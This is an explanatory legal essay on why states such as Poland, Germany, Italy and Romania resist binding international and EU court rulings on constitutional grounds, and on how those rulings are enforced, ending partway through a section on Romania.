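# Enforcing international rulings against states that put their constitution first

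## What an international ruling binds a state to do

On 7 October 2021 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal, in *Assessment of the conformity to the Polish Constitution of selected provisions* (2021), declared parts of the European Union's treaties, as interpreted by the EU's highest court, incompatible with Poland's constitution. That court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, had been ruling on how Poland organises its judiciary and appoints its judges. On 18 December 2025 it ruled that Poland had broken EU law through the acts of its Constitutional Tribunal, according to the court's press release, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025). It also held that Poland could not escape its obligations by invoking its constitutional identity, meaning the core of a constitution that the state says no treaty may affect.

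A supranational ruling is a decision of an international court or treaty body that legally binds a member state without that state's further consent. Constitutional supremacy is the claim that a state's constitution prevails inside that state over any treaty or international ruling. A government can accept both for decades without trouble. They conflict when a ruling requires something that the constitution, or the court with authority to interpret it, forbids. Such conflicts can arise wherever states have set up a court or committee with power to decide against them.

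### Signatories, parties and members

A ruling can bind a state only if the state has accepted the treaty behind it, and a signature is usually not enough. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party as a state that has consented to the treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Signature alone can express that consent if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agreed to it. Otherwise a representative signs subject to ratification, and the state commits itself later, typically by depositing a formal instrument. Ratification here means this act towards other states. The vote in a national parliament, often also called ratification, is a separate, domestic step. Even a state that has ratified is not a party until the treaty enters into force, which may require ratification by enough other states.

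A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has much weaker obligations than a party. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that only signed the treaty, or never joined it, therefore needs no constitutional argument for ignoring a ruling under it, so the hard cases all concern parties.

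A state can be party to a treaty without being subject to a court. Ferrer Lloret (2025), in *El ordenamiento internacional ante el incumplimiento de las decisiones de sus tribunales*, a comparison of three international courts, explains that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court in The Hague, needs a state's separate consent to its jurisdiction. Of the 193 UN members, 74 have accepted that jurisdiction in general terms. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them, and its acceptance has many exceptions. In May 2025 the ICJ struck Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates under the Genocide Convention from its list, because the Emirates had entered a reservation to the clause that gives the court jurisdiction. Once a state has consented, the ICJ's judgments in its cases are final, cannot be appealed, and bind the parties.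 The court's interim measures, which it orders while a case is pending to prevent damage before the final judgment, are also binding.

In the EU a state gives this consent once, when it joins. The European Commission, the EU's executive, or another member state can then bring infringement proceedings, which ask the Court of Justice to find that a member has broken EU law, and the accused member cannot decline to appear. EU law also operates directly inside the member states. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal accepted this and called it a departure from the traditional understanding of legal sovereignty. Under the principle of primacy, EU law also prevails over conflicting national law, which the Court of Justice takes to include national constitutions. *The judgment of the Constitutional Tribunal of 7th October 2021, K 3/21*, a law-journal article on the Polish ruling, points out that the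 Court developed this principle itself. This matters to the dispute because a government can admit that it ratified the treaties and still deny that it ever agreed to put them above its constitution.

The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) applies the European Convention on Human Rights to the members of the Council of Europe. The effect of its judgments falls somewhere between that of rulings from the courts in The Hague and Luxembourg. They bind the states concerned but do not automatically override national law.

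### The rule against pleading one's own law

The law between states is fairly clear that a constitution does not excuse a failure to perform a treaty. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges parties to perform treaties in good faith, and under Article 27 a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. If domestic law were an excuse, any party could release itself from any treaty by passing a statute, and the other parties would have received nothing for their own promises.

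Costa Rica and Guatemala evidently feared that "internal law" in Article 27 includes the constitution. Palombino (2015), in *Compliance with International Judgments*, a study of national courts that resist such judgments, records that each state attached a statement confining the article to ordinary legislation, and that no other state entered a reservation to it. A state cannot avoid the rule by staying out of the Convention, because the ICJ held in 2012, in a case that Belgium brought against Senegal, that Article 27 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

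The older authority dates from 1932, thirty-seven years before the Convention, and expressly addresses constitutions. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles separated Danzig, an almost wholly German port, from Germany and made it a Free City, with a constitution guaranteed by the League of Nations. Poland complained that Danzig was mistreating its Polish residents, and wanted to bring disputes about how Danzig applied its own constitution before the League's organs. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this in *Traitement des nationaux polonais à Dantzig*. It held that Danzig's constitution was, for Poland, the constitution of a foreign state, and that a state can hold another state only to international law, not to that other state's constitution. It added that, conversely, "a State cannot adduce as against another State its own Constitution" to evade its international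 obligations. If applying its constitution led Danzig to break a treaty, Danzig would be responsible for that breach, whatever its constitution said.

There are two reasons for caution about this precedent. The opinion, which concerned Poland's complaint about Danzig's constitution, was advisory, and the sentence that lawyers now quote was the converse of the point on which Poland lost. But the court relied on both points when it concluded that only international law and the treaties in force could settle how Danzig must treat Poles, and Palombino regards the opinion as the most clarifying decision on the question.

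The Convention allows one narrow exception, in Article 46. A state may argue that its consent to a treaty was invalid because it gave that consent in breach of its internal law, but only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance about the competence to conclude treaties. A breach is manifest if any other state, acting normally and in good faith, would have noticed it. For example, the breach might qualify if a president ratifies a treaty alone when the constitution plainly requires a vote in parliament. An objection to the treaty's content does not qualify, even if it rests on a fundamental constitutional principle. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to make an otherwise valid argument if it learns the facts and then carries on as though the treaty were valid.

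Poland's tribunal argued instead that EU authorities had acted outside the powers Poland conferred on them, and that rules made outside those limits are not binding international law for Poland. This argument is cleverer than the one Article 27 blocks, because it denies that an obligation exists rather than excusing the breach of one. The outcome then depends on who decides how far the obligation reaches.

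A binding international ruling normally requires a state to achieve a particular result. Ferrer Lloret describes a principle of free choice of means, under which the state decides which of its organs will act and how, within whatever margin the court leaves it. It may amend a statute, reopen a trial or pay compensation. If the constitution prevents the result, amending it is, from the international point of view, one more means of achieving that result.

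### Monism and dualism

Article 27 governs states' obligations to one another, not what a judge in Warsaw or Texas must do when someone relies on a treaty in court. States have settled that question differently. In a monist state, a treaty becomes part of domestic law once the state ratifies it, and courts can apply it without further legislation. A dualist state treats international and domestic law as separate systems, so a treaty has no effect in court until the legislature turns it into a statute.

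Poland is close to the monist model. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal explained that a ratified agreement forms part of the Polish legal system once it has been ratified and published in the official journal. Agreements that parliament approved by statute take precedence over ordinary statutes but rank below the constitution. The Polish arrangement shows that how a treaty enters the legal system is separate from what rank it holds there, so monist states are not necessarily more obedient than others.

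The United States mixes the two models. Its courts apply self-executing treaties directly and treat the rest as a dualist state would. Palombino gives the best-known illustration, the *Avena* case. In 2004 the ICJ found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican nationals, whom state courts had sentenced to death, of their right to contact their consulate. It required American courts to review and reconsider the convictions. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that *Avena* had created an international obligation for the United States but held that the judgment was not domestic law. The treaties behind it needed an implementing statute to produce binding federal law, Congress had not passed one, and the president could not replace it with a memorandum.

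Nobody in *Medellín* claimed that the ICJ's judgment violated the constitution. Palombino argues that the Supreme Court's technical reason for not enforcing it still served a constitutional purpose, because it protected the separation of powers between Congress, the president and the courts. If he is right, counting only open refusals understates how often states resist rulings for constitutional reasons.

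### Two courts, two founding texts

A Polish judge may face conflicting decisions from the EU Court of Justice and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. If she starts from the EU treaties, she reasons that they give the Court of Justice the final say on EU law, that the limits of the EU's powers are themselves a question of EU law, and that the Court of Justice's judgment therefore governs. If she starts from the Polish constitution, she reasons that it is supreme, that it empowers the Constitutional Tribunal to review treaties, and that the Court of Justice has authority in Poland only as far as the constitution allows. Both arguments are valid, but each assumes its starting point and cannot prove it to someone who rejects it.

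The Polish Constitutional Tribunal and the Court of Justice of the European Union disagree about less than one might expect. The tribunal accepted that the Court of Justice alone interprets EU law, but claimed "the last word" on whether any norm, including an EU norm, conforms to the Polish constitution. The Court of Justice holds that national courts cannot unilaterally set the limits of the EU's powers. A national court with doubts about those limits may raise them only by asking the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, which it must then follow. The Polish tribunal saw no need to ask for one.

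No higher court can settle a conflict between an international court and a national one. The ICJ decides disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction and does not hear appeals. Palombino concludes that such a conflict sometimes has no formal solution, though scholars disagree about how much this concedes to national courts. He discusses a commentary on Article 27 in which Schmalenbach treats national judgments as expressing only the national system's view, which would leave the supremacy of international law intact. Palombino is not entirely convinced. He observes that courts that resist a ruling increasingly try to justify themselves in terms that international lawyers could tolerate, and he reads this as tacit recognition that international law is supreme.

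The stand-off is between courts, but the state is in a weaker position because it is responsible to other states for what its judges do, just as it is for what its ministers do. In 2025 the Court of Justice in Luxembourg ruled against Poland over a breach by its Constitutional Tribunal. The Court also found that the tribunal was not independent of the government, but Poland would have been responsible for the breach even if it had been.

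### Bound, effective, enforceable

Arguments about defiant states go wrong mostly because they confuse three questions: whether the ruling binds the state, whether it has effect inside the state, so that judges and officials there must act on it, and whether anyone can make the state comply.

Whether a ruling binds a state, whether it has effect in the state's own courts, and whether the state can be compelled to comply are separate questions. *Avena* bound the United States but had no effect in a Texas court, and the president could not give it effect by order. In the Polish case, the Court of Justice of the European Union says its rulings bind, while Polish institutions split over their effect at home. The Polish Constitutional Tribunal itself noted that Poland's Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court had been carrying out the Court of Justice's judgments. The Court of Justice also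 points out that if a state ignores a judgment, the European Commission can return to it and seek financial penalties. Newsday reported that the Commission also suspended payments of funds to Poland.

Outside the EU, the means of enforcement are weaker. According to Ferrer Lloret, compliance with all three of the courts he compares depends on the agreement and cooperation of the state's own authorities. States carry out a high percentage of the ICJ's decisions, but the ICJ mostly judges states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so that figure is a poor guide to what happens when a government seriously objects. His examples of refusal include China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea award and the failure of Russia and Turkey to comply with many Strasbourg judgments. Delay can be as effective as refusal. The ICJ ruled against Albania in the Corfu Channel case in 1949, and the United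 Kingdom obtained its compensation through an agreement in 1992.

Short of expelling the state, those who want it to comply can try the following:

- The state's own courts apply the ruling against its government.
- An international court imposes a fine, often a periodic penalty payment (a sum for each day of non-compliance), and the creditor may collect it by offsetting, that is, by deducting it from money it owes the state.
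- A funder makes its payments depend on stated legal conditions, which is known as conditionality.
- A political body supervises compliance, or suspends some of the state's rights as a member.
- Other states suspend treaty obligations towards it or take countermeasures, otherwise unlawful acts that the law permits within limits to induce compliance, and creditors seize its assets abroad.
- The parties negotiate a settlement.

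## How states argue that their constitution comes first

A government that refuses a ruling on constitutional grounds can mean at least four different things:

- The constitution outranks every treaty, so a ruling that conflicts with it has no effect at home, whatever its subject.
- The international body acted ultra vires, that is, outside the powers that the states gave it. A national court that examines this carries out ultra vires review.
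- The ruling touches the state's constitutional identity.
- The ruling violates a basic right that the constitution guarantees to individuals.

These objections call for different answers. An objection that the constitution ranks above the treaty disappears if the state amends its constitution. A state that argues ultra vires accepts the treaty it signed and wants the international body to stay within the powers the treaty gives it. An objection based on constitutional identity is the hardest to satisfy. Germany, for example, bars even constitutional amendments from changing the core of its constitution, so a conflict with that core can end only if the ruling changes or Germany leaves the treaty. An objection based on basic rights can end once the right is adequately protected in another way. In practice, courts freely combine these arguments.

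### From Costa to Honeywell

The European dispute began when Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer and shareholder in a power company that Italy had nationalised, refused to pay his electricity bill from the new state utility, ENEL. He argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty that had founded the European Economic Community. Italy's Constitutional Court held in March 1964 that the nationalisation statute prevailed because it was later than the statute approving the treaty. Four months later, in *Costa v ENEL*, the Court of Justice held that law stemming from the treaty is an independent source of law, and that domestic provisions, "however framed", cannot override it without depriving it of its character as Community law. The Court's main reason was the practical one that the same rule would bind in one country but not in another if a later national statute could displace a common obligation.

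*Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970) extended the principle in *Costa*, which concerned a statute, to constitutions. A German trading company had lost a deposit because it exported less maize meal than its licence required, and an administrative court in Frankfurt thought the deposit scheme violated the company's rights under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The Court of Justice replied that a Community measure remains valid, and still has effect in a member state, even if it conflicts with fundamental rights as that state's constitution formulates them or with the principles of its constitutional structure. It added that Community law contains its own fundamental rights, drawn from the member states' shared constitutional traditions. It examined the deposit under those rights and upheld it.

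The Frankfurt judges were unconvinced and referred the dispute over the deposit to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. Lawyers call its 1974 decision *Solange I*, after the German for "as long as". The court held that German courts could refer Community rules to it for review as long as the Community had no catalogue of fundamental rights that was adopted by a parliament, in settled force and adequate by comparison with the Basic Law. The referring court first had to obtain a ruling from the Court of Justice, and then had to consider the rule, as interpreted in that ruling, inapplicable because it conflicted with a German basic right. The Constitutional Court also upheld the deposit.

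In *Solange II* (1986), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reversed its earlier presumption. It will not review Community legislation against German basic rights as long as the Communities, and in particular the case law of the Court of Justice, generally ensure effective protection of fundamental rights that is substantially similar to what the Basic Law unconditionally requires. The Community still had no catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament, but the German court accepted case law in its place. Since a 2000 decision about banana imports, a complaint is admissible only if it shows that protection has generally fallen below the required level, not just that the Court of Justice made one bad ruling.

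Defenders of national review can point to the two *Solange* decisions as evidence that resistance improves international courts. The timing supports this claim, though imperfectly, because the Court of Justice had announced its own protection of fundamental rights four years before the German Constitutional Court threatened any resistance.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court largely stopped reviewing whether European acts respect fundamental rights, but it established two other grounds for reviewing them. In its Maastricht judgment of 1993, it claimed the authority to examine whether European acts stay within the powers Germany has transferred. Its Lisbon judgment of 2009 added identity review, which protects the principles that Article 79(3) of the Basic Law puts beyond amendment, including human dignity and democracy.

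*Honeywell* (2010) then set out when ultra vires review can succeed. An employer complained that Germany's Federal Labour Court had set aside a statute on fixed-term contracts for older workers. The labour court had done so because of *Mangold*, a 2005 ruling on age discrimination in which, critics said, the Court of Justice had invented a principle. Karlsruhe laid down three conditions:

- The Court of Justice must first have had the chance to interpret the treaties, and to rule on the act in question, through a preliminary ruling.
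- The act must manifestly exceed the EU's powers.
- It must also bring about a structurally significant shift of powers at the expense of the member states.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court grants the Court of Justice a right to tolerance of error, so an error alone does not stop a judgment from binding in Germany. The German court accepted the *Mangold* judgment under this standard. In 2020, in a dispute about the European Central Bank's bond purchases, it found for the first time that a European institution had exceeded its powers.

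### Poland's two judgments of 2021

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal borrowed the German court's terms but did not observe the conditions that court attaches to them. Its first such judgment concerned the Disciplinary Chamber, a section of the Supreme Court that the governing Law and Justice party (PiS) had set up. On 8 April 2020 the Court of Justice ordered Poland, as an interim measure, to suspend the rules that let the chamber hear disciplinary cases against judges, because the chamber's independence was in doubt. The chamber then asked the Constitutional Tribunal whether the constitution allowed Poland to obey the order.

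On 14 July 2021, in case P 7/20, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that EU interim measures on the organisation of Polish courts violated Poland's constitutional identity and the principle of conferral, under which the EU has only the powers that its members give it (Wahl, 2026, *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*). The case concerned Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires members to cooperate loyally, and Article 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which empowers the Court of Justice to order interim measures. The dispute over the Polish Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber later led to daily fines against Poland.

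Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki requested the second judgment, K 3/21. The Court of Justice had held in March 2021 that Polish courts must be able to review how the state had appointed judges, and it ruled on the subject again on 6 October. The tribunal ruled the next day. It declared the following incompatible with the constitution:

- Articles 1 and 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, in so far as EU authorities act under them outside the powers that Poland conferred, the constitution loses its place as supreme law, and Poland can no longer function as a sovereign and democratic state.
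- Article 19(1), which obliges members to provide effective legal protection, in so far as it lets Polish courts pass over the constitution or apply provisions that are no longer in force.
- Article 19(1) together with Article 2, which lists the EU's values, in so far as they let Polish courts review the appointment of judges, including the resolutions of the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that proposes candidates.

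The last of these had the most immediate use because it protected the government's judicial appointments from other Polish judges. The chamber that faced suspension made one request and the head of the government whose reforms were under attack made the other, so both had a direct interest in the answer.

### The reply from Luxembourg

The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Poland in December 2021 and took it to the Court of Justice in 2023. Poland had changed governments by the time the Court ruled in case C-448/23, more than four years after K 3/21. Donald Tusk's cabinet withdrew the country's defence and accepted every complaint, according to *What goes around comes around*, a Diritti Comparati commentary on the case. The Court held that it still had to decide for itself whether Poland had broken the law.

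The Court found that the October judgment's bar on Polish judges reviewing appointments was manifestly incompatible with Article 19(1). It also held that the tribunal, by calling the interim measures ultra vires in the July judgment, had disputed the very principle that Poland must meet its obligations. The Court accepted that organising the courts is a national power, but held that a member state must use that power consistently with EU law and may not lower its protection of the rule of law after joining. It rejected the plea of constitutional identity because of how it read Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges the EU to respect national identities. The Court read that article together with Articles 2 and 19, and concluded that it does not allow any member state to depart unilaterally from EU law.

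The judgment affects more countries than Poland. Wahl reads it as barring every national court from overriding the primacy of EU law on grounds of constitutional identity or ultra vires review. On that reading, even the careful German test would be unlawful. A German court that follows *Honeywell* asks the Court of Justice first, as that court demands, but keeps the right to reject the answer, which the Court of Justice does not allow.

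Two sets of appointments led the Court to find that the Polish tribunal is not independent. In October 2015 the outgoing Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elected three judges to seats that were becoming vacant, but President Andrzej Duda refused to swear them in (Notes from Poland, 2025). In December the new PiS majority elected three other people to the same seats, and Duda let them take office. A year later the tribunal chose candidates for its presidency at a meeting called with same-day notice. Eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote and asked for a postponement so that the absent fifteenth judge could attend. The candidates went forward without the majority support that the Polish constitution requires.

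Poland's Constitutional Tribunal responded on the day of the ruling, in a statement that appears in Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate*. The tribunal said that the Court of Justice had exceeded its authority, had no power to assess the Polish constitution or constitutional court, and had changed nothing for Poland's constitutional bodies. It argued that Poland had not given up the supremacy of its constitution or transferred power over its judicial system by joining the EU. It said it had already ruled this way in 2005, ten years before the dispute about the rule of law.

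The 2005 precedent helps the tribunal less than the statement implies. In that judgment, on the treaty by which Poland joined the EU, the tribunal did hold that the constitution remains supreme. But it also said that if interpretation could not remove a conflict with EU law, Poland could amend its constitution, seek a change in EU law, or leave the Union. It did not include the option of staying in the Union while disregarding the rule.

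The tribunal kept to its position in 2026. In September, Mokrzanowska (2026) reported on a further ruling about the limits of the Court of Justice's powers. The article, *TK uderzył w kompetencje TSUE. „Żaden polski sąd nie jest związany”*, has the words "no Polish court is bound" in its headline.

### The struggle for the tribunal

By then Polish politicians were fighting over who sat on the tribunal. In March 2024 the Sejm had declared that the tribunal lacked legitimacy, and the authorities had since ignored its decisions. From December 2025 only nine of its 15 seats were filled, two short of the number needed for a valid full bench, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court rejects four new judges amid standoff* (2026).

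The Sejm elected six judges to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal on 13 March 2026. The law requires new judges to take an oath "before" the president, but President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supports, swore in only two of the six (Polskie Radio, *Polish president swears in two new Constitutional Tribunal judges*, 2026). The other four took the oath in the Sejm. Bogdan Święczkowski, the tribunal's president, refused to let them hear cases, according to UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in the Sejm without Karol Nawrocki*.

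European bodies supported the four. On 5 May the Strasbourg Court ordered Poland, as an interim measure, to stop obstructing them. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded on 13 October that the president has no power to reassess people whom the Sejm has elected, and that they may take the oath in another way. In *RPO*, Poland's ombudsman, Gregorczyk-Abram, cites both to defend the new judges. She adds that the years of conflict have harmed ordinary people by leaving Poland without a working court to check tax rules, social benefits or workers' rights against the constitution.

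The Strasbourg order did not get the judges seated. On 30 October, a group of judges whom the Sejm had elected that year entered the building amid protests. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended the tribunal's president and vice-president for 30 days for obstructing its work, according to Jaraczewski's *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (2026). On 3 November, eight judges, all elected in 2026, held a general assembly, which normally requires ten, and decided that eight was enough. Święczkowski and Nawrocki called the takeover a coup, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026).

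The Supreme Court annulled the suspensions on 10 November. Korwin-Piotrowska replied that no other court has that power, UA.News' *Poland schedules disciplinary hearings in cases involving Constitutional Tribunal leaders* reports. Later that month the tribunal's disciplinary court suspended Święczkowski for twelve months, and the Strasbourg Court resumed more than 1,600 cases about irregularities in the Polish judiciary, according to Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional de Polonia suspende a su expresidente*. Poland thus had two rival leaderships of the tribunal, which claims the final say on the country's constitution.

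The defect that began the dispute has nearly resolved itself. According to Infor.pl's *Sędziowie, dublerzy i wakaty. Kto jest kim w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym?*, only one judge still holds a seat that dates from the irregular elections of December 2015, and parliament is due to choose his successor in January 2027.

### Italy and the victims of Nazi crimes

Italy's government wanted to comply with an ICJ ruling, but the Constitutional Court stopped it. From 2004, Italian courts let victims of Nazi deportation and forced labour sue Germany for compensation. Germany claimed state immunity, the customary rule that one state's courts may not try another state for its sovereign acts. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the ICJ agreed with Germany by twelve votes to three, and ordered Italy to ensure, by legislation or other means of its choosing, that the judgments against Germany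 ceased to have effect.

Italy complied with the ICJ's ruling at first. Several courts dismissed the claims, and in January 2013 parliament passed Law No. 5/2013, which required judges to respect such rulings. A year later a court in Florence asked the Constitutional Court whether the constitution permitted this requirement. The government's lawyers had argued on Germany's side.

The Constitutional Court answered in Judgment 238/2014, on 22 October 2014. As *Simoncioni v. Germany*, a 2015 case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains, the court conceded that no national court may review the ICJ's interpretation of international law. It asked only whether the rule, as the ICJ had stated it, could operate inside Italy. Articles 2 and 24 of the Italian constitution protect inviolable rights and access to justice. Access to justice may be restricted for other public interests,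 including good relations with foreign states, if the restriction is proportionate. Here the restriction was disproportionate because the victims of war crimes and crimes against humanity had no other means of redress, as the ICJ had acknowledged.

The Court therefore held that the customary rule of immunity had never entered Italian law insofar as it covered such crimes. It also held that the statute incorporating the UN Charter was unconstitutional to the extent that it obliged Italy to comply with this part of the 2012 ruling. Italy's other duties under the Charter, including the general duty to obey the ICJ, remained. Finally, the Court struck down the relevant article of Law No. 5/2013. The case note criticises this last step as too broad, because the article also covered ICJ rulings unrelated to grave crimes.

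Judgment 238/2014 dealt only with immunity from suit and did not change the separate immunity that protects a state's property from seizure. Claimants won new judgments and nevertheless tried to enforce them against German state property in Rome. Germany returned to the ICJ on 29 April 2022 and asked for interim measures to prevent a forced sale. The next day Italy adopted Decree-Law No. 36/2022, which created a compensation fund for victims of the Third Reich's crimes and ended enforcement against German property. Claimants with final judgments would collect from the fund instead. Within days Germany withdrew its request for interim measures.

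A judge in Rome then asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could stop people who had already won their cases from enforcing the judgments. In Judgment 159/2023 the Court held that it could, because the fund gave them equivalent protection. This is consistent with its 2014 reasoning, half of which rested on the victims' lack of any other remedy.

Italy satisfied its own constitution with a fund that uses Italian treasury money to pay for crimes Germany committed. The fund did not bring Italy fully into line with the ICJ, because Italian courts can still hear claims against Germany, and the ICJ held in 2012 that hearing them violates immunity. Germany withdrew its request for interim measures in the new case but did not drop the case, which was still pending in 2025 without a judgment on the merits.

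### Does consent settle who judges the limits?

The argument for the international court starts from what the states signed. Under Article 36(6) of its Statute, the ICJ settles disputes about its own jurisdiction. The EU treaties let the Court of Justice annul EU acts for lack of competence, and require national courts of last instance to refer questions of EU law to it. The treaties contain no article on primacy, but Poland joined forty years after the Court established the principle in *Costa*, and the conference that adopted the Lisbon Treaty attached a declaration recalling the Court's case law on it. Each state gave up judging its own obligations because the others did the same. If 27 constitutional courts could each decide where the EU's powers end, there would soon be 27 versions of the treaties, and governments would have good reason to prefer the one that suited them.

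States that put their constitution first argue that the EU has only the powers its members confer, and that a limit on those powers is weak if only the institution it restrains can interpret it. Governments cannot easily correct a bad judgment on the treaties, because amending them requires every member's agreement. These states also argue that a parliament cannot transfer a power its constitution never gave it. They add that if joining the EU after *Costa* counts as consent to the primacy of EU law, then living with the German court's reservations since *Solange* in 1974 should also count as some evidence of consent.

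Consent still settles most of the matter, because a state that accepts a court's jurisdiction accepts that it will sometimes lose arguments about how far the treaty reaches. It is harder to argue that the state agreed in advance to a judgment that plainly abandons the treaty's text. *Honeywell* is meant to provide for those rare judgments without treating every disagreement as one.

Referring a question to the Court of Justice before refusing to comply can also work. In *Taricco* (2015), the Court of Justice told Italian judges to disregard limitation periods that let serious VAT fraud go unpunished. The Italian Constitutional Court thought this violated the principle that the law must define crimes and penalties in advance. In 2017 it referred the question back to the Court of Justice and made clear that it might refuse to apply the ruling. The Court of Justice then accepted that Italian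 judges need not disregard the limitation periods where doing so would breach that principle. The threat probably helped, which supports the case for national review, but the Italian court made it as part of a referral.

In K 3/21, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled without referring any question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Its argument is also weak because it declared treaty articles that Poland had ratified unconstitutional, as the Luxembourg court interpreted them. An argument that a court exceeded its powers under a treaty cannot apply to the treaty's own articles, so the tribunal was now arguing that the constitution ranks above the treaty. Its own 2005 judgment had already listed the remedies for such a conflict: amending the constitution, seeking a change in EU law, or leaving the EU.

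The Italian court in 2014 did not dispute the ICJ's powers. It left Italy responsible under international law and hoped its judgment would help change the rule of immunity. This position was more candid than the Polish one, but Germany still faced a new round of lawsuits as a result.

### When the court itself has been captured

The principle that the EU may not exceed its powers is as valid when Poland's captured Constitutional Tribunal invokes it as when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court does. But once a government has captured a court, outsiders no longer have a reason to defer to how that court applies the principle. They give a constitutional court's judgment more weight than a minister's statement because its judges are supposed to have no stake in the government's success. If the governing party fills seats on the court unlawfully and the prime minister then asks those judges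 to approve his reforms, their ruling adds little to his own opinion.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal itself ruled, on 3 and 9 December 2015, that the election of the disputed judges was unconstitutional. It did so before those judges could change the outcome. The Court of Justice relied on breaches of Poland's own appointment rules, so it did not have to invent a European standard for choosing constitutional judges. The Strasbourg Court had also found, in *Xero Flor v. Poland* on 7 May 2021, that the presence of an unlawfully elected judge on the tribunal's bench violated the right to a tribunal established by law. That judgment came two months before P 7/20, so it could not have been retaliation for the tribunal's attack on EU law.

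The Court of Justice is easier to criticise on that point, because it was judging a court that had rejected its authority. Łukasz Bernaciński of Ordo Iuris, a conservative legal institute, told Brussels Signal that the Court of Justice had used the rule of law as a pretext to review a national constitutional court's composition and place in the state. In his view, Poland never transferred that subject to the EU. The timing gives his complaint some support. Diritti Comparati, which welcomes the judgment, faults the Commission for raising the Polish tribunal's independence only after the tribunal had attacked the primacy of EU law. A government could reasonably suspect that the Commission would not have acted against a court that had the same defects but accepted EU primacy.

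When Russia's Constitutional Court claimed the power to block judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, it cited German and Italian precedents. Independent courts that reserve a right to refuse international rulings in extreme cases cannot control who borrows their reasoning. Because a politically controlled court may make the same legal arguments as an independent one, the case against it has to rest on facts about how its judges are appointed and what pressure they face.

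In Poland in late 2026, those facts are themselves in dispute. Three chambers of the Supreme Court have resolved that only judges who took the oath in the president's presence can issue valid tribunal rulings. Most of the more than 40 judges who took part were appointed under the procedure in use since 2017, according to TVN24's *Uchwała trzech izb Sądu Najwyższego w sprawie orzeczeń Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*. A deputy justice minister dismissed the meeting as a gathering of people with no right to sit on the Supreme Court. The government can rely on the Strasbourg order and the Venice Commission's opinion. A European Commission spokesman has also said that electing the eight new judges is a matter for the Sejm, as Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o Trybunał. „Mały Orbán” skrytykował polskie władze* reports.

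That support concerns the judges' right to their seats. The Strasbourg order and the Venice opinion came before the takeover, so they could not settle whether one judge may suspend the tribunal's president or whether eight judges make a quorum. A government that appeals to European courts because its predecessor broke the appointment rules has to meet the same standard. If it does not, a later majority can use the same methods to replace the judges again.

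## Enforcement through a state's own courts

Judges can carry out an international ruling without the government's help, which is partly why governments fight over who sits on a court. When a judge applies the ruling in an ordinary lawsuit and sets aside the national law that conflicts with it, the result is a domestic judgment, which officials normally obey. A government that wants to resist must then defy its own courts as well as an international one. No other state has to threaten anything, and the main expense is the lawsuit.

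### From a local case to Luxembourg and back

The EU relies heavily on this method. The president of the Court of Justice, Lenaerts (2026), in *A Constructive Dialogue*, describes national courts as "the courts of general jurisdiction for EU law". A dispute typically goes through four steps:

1. Someone sues, or faces prosecution, in a local court and argues that a national rule breaches EU law.
2. If the judge is unsure what EU law requires, she suspends the case and sends questions to the Court of Justice. This is a preliminary reference, under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. She needs nobody's permission. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must normally refer.
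3. The Court of Justice interprets the EU rule but leaves the dispute itself to her. Its answer binds her and any other national court that faces the same issue.
4. She decides the case. If she cannot reconcile the national rule with the answer, she disapplies it.

A court disapplies a rule when it decides a case as though the rule did not exist. The rule stays on the statute book until parliament or a constitutional court removes it. The duty to disapply national statutes that conflict with Community law goes back to *Simmenthal* (1978), in which an importer of French beef challenged Italy's fees for health inspections at the border. Italian judges had to ask the Constitutional Court to strike down such statutes. The Court of Justice held that judges must themselves refuse to apply them, without waiting for anyone to annul them.

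In much of continental Europe, only the constitutional court may overrule parliament. *Simmenthal* therefore gave every local magistrate a power that the national constitution had reserved for a single court. This helps explain why constitutional courts have led so much of the resistance.

### Romania's judges between two courts

Romania's Constitutional Court tried to block the fourth step. Romania had set up a special section of prosecutors with exclusive power to investigate judges and other prosecutors. On 18 May 2021 the Court of Justice held that EU law allowed such a section only if the sound administration of justice required it and safeguards prevented its political use. Three weeks later, in decision 390/2021, the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the section.

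The Constitutional Court added that once it has found a statute constitutional, ordinary courts may not examine whether the statute complies with EU law. It reasoned that because Romania's constitution gives EU law priority, a statute that respects the constitution also complies with EU law. A judge could still ask the EU Court of Justice a question, but she could not act on an answer that contradicted the Constitutional Court. Romanian law also made disobeying the Constitutional Court a disciplinary offence.

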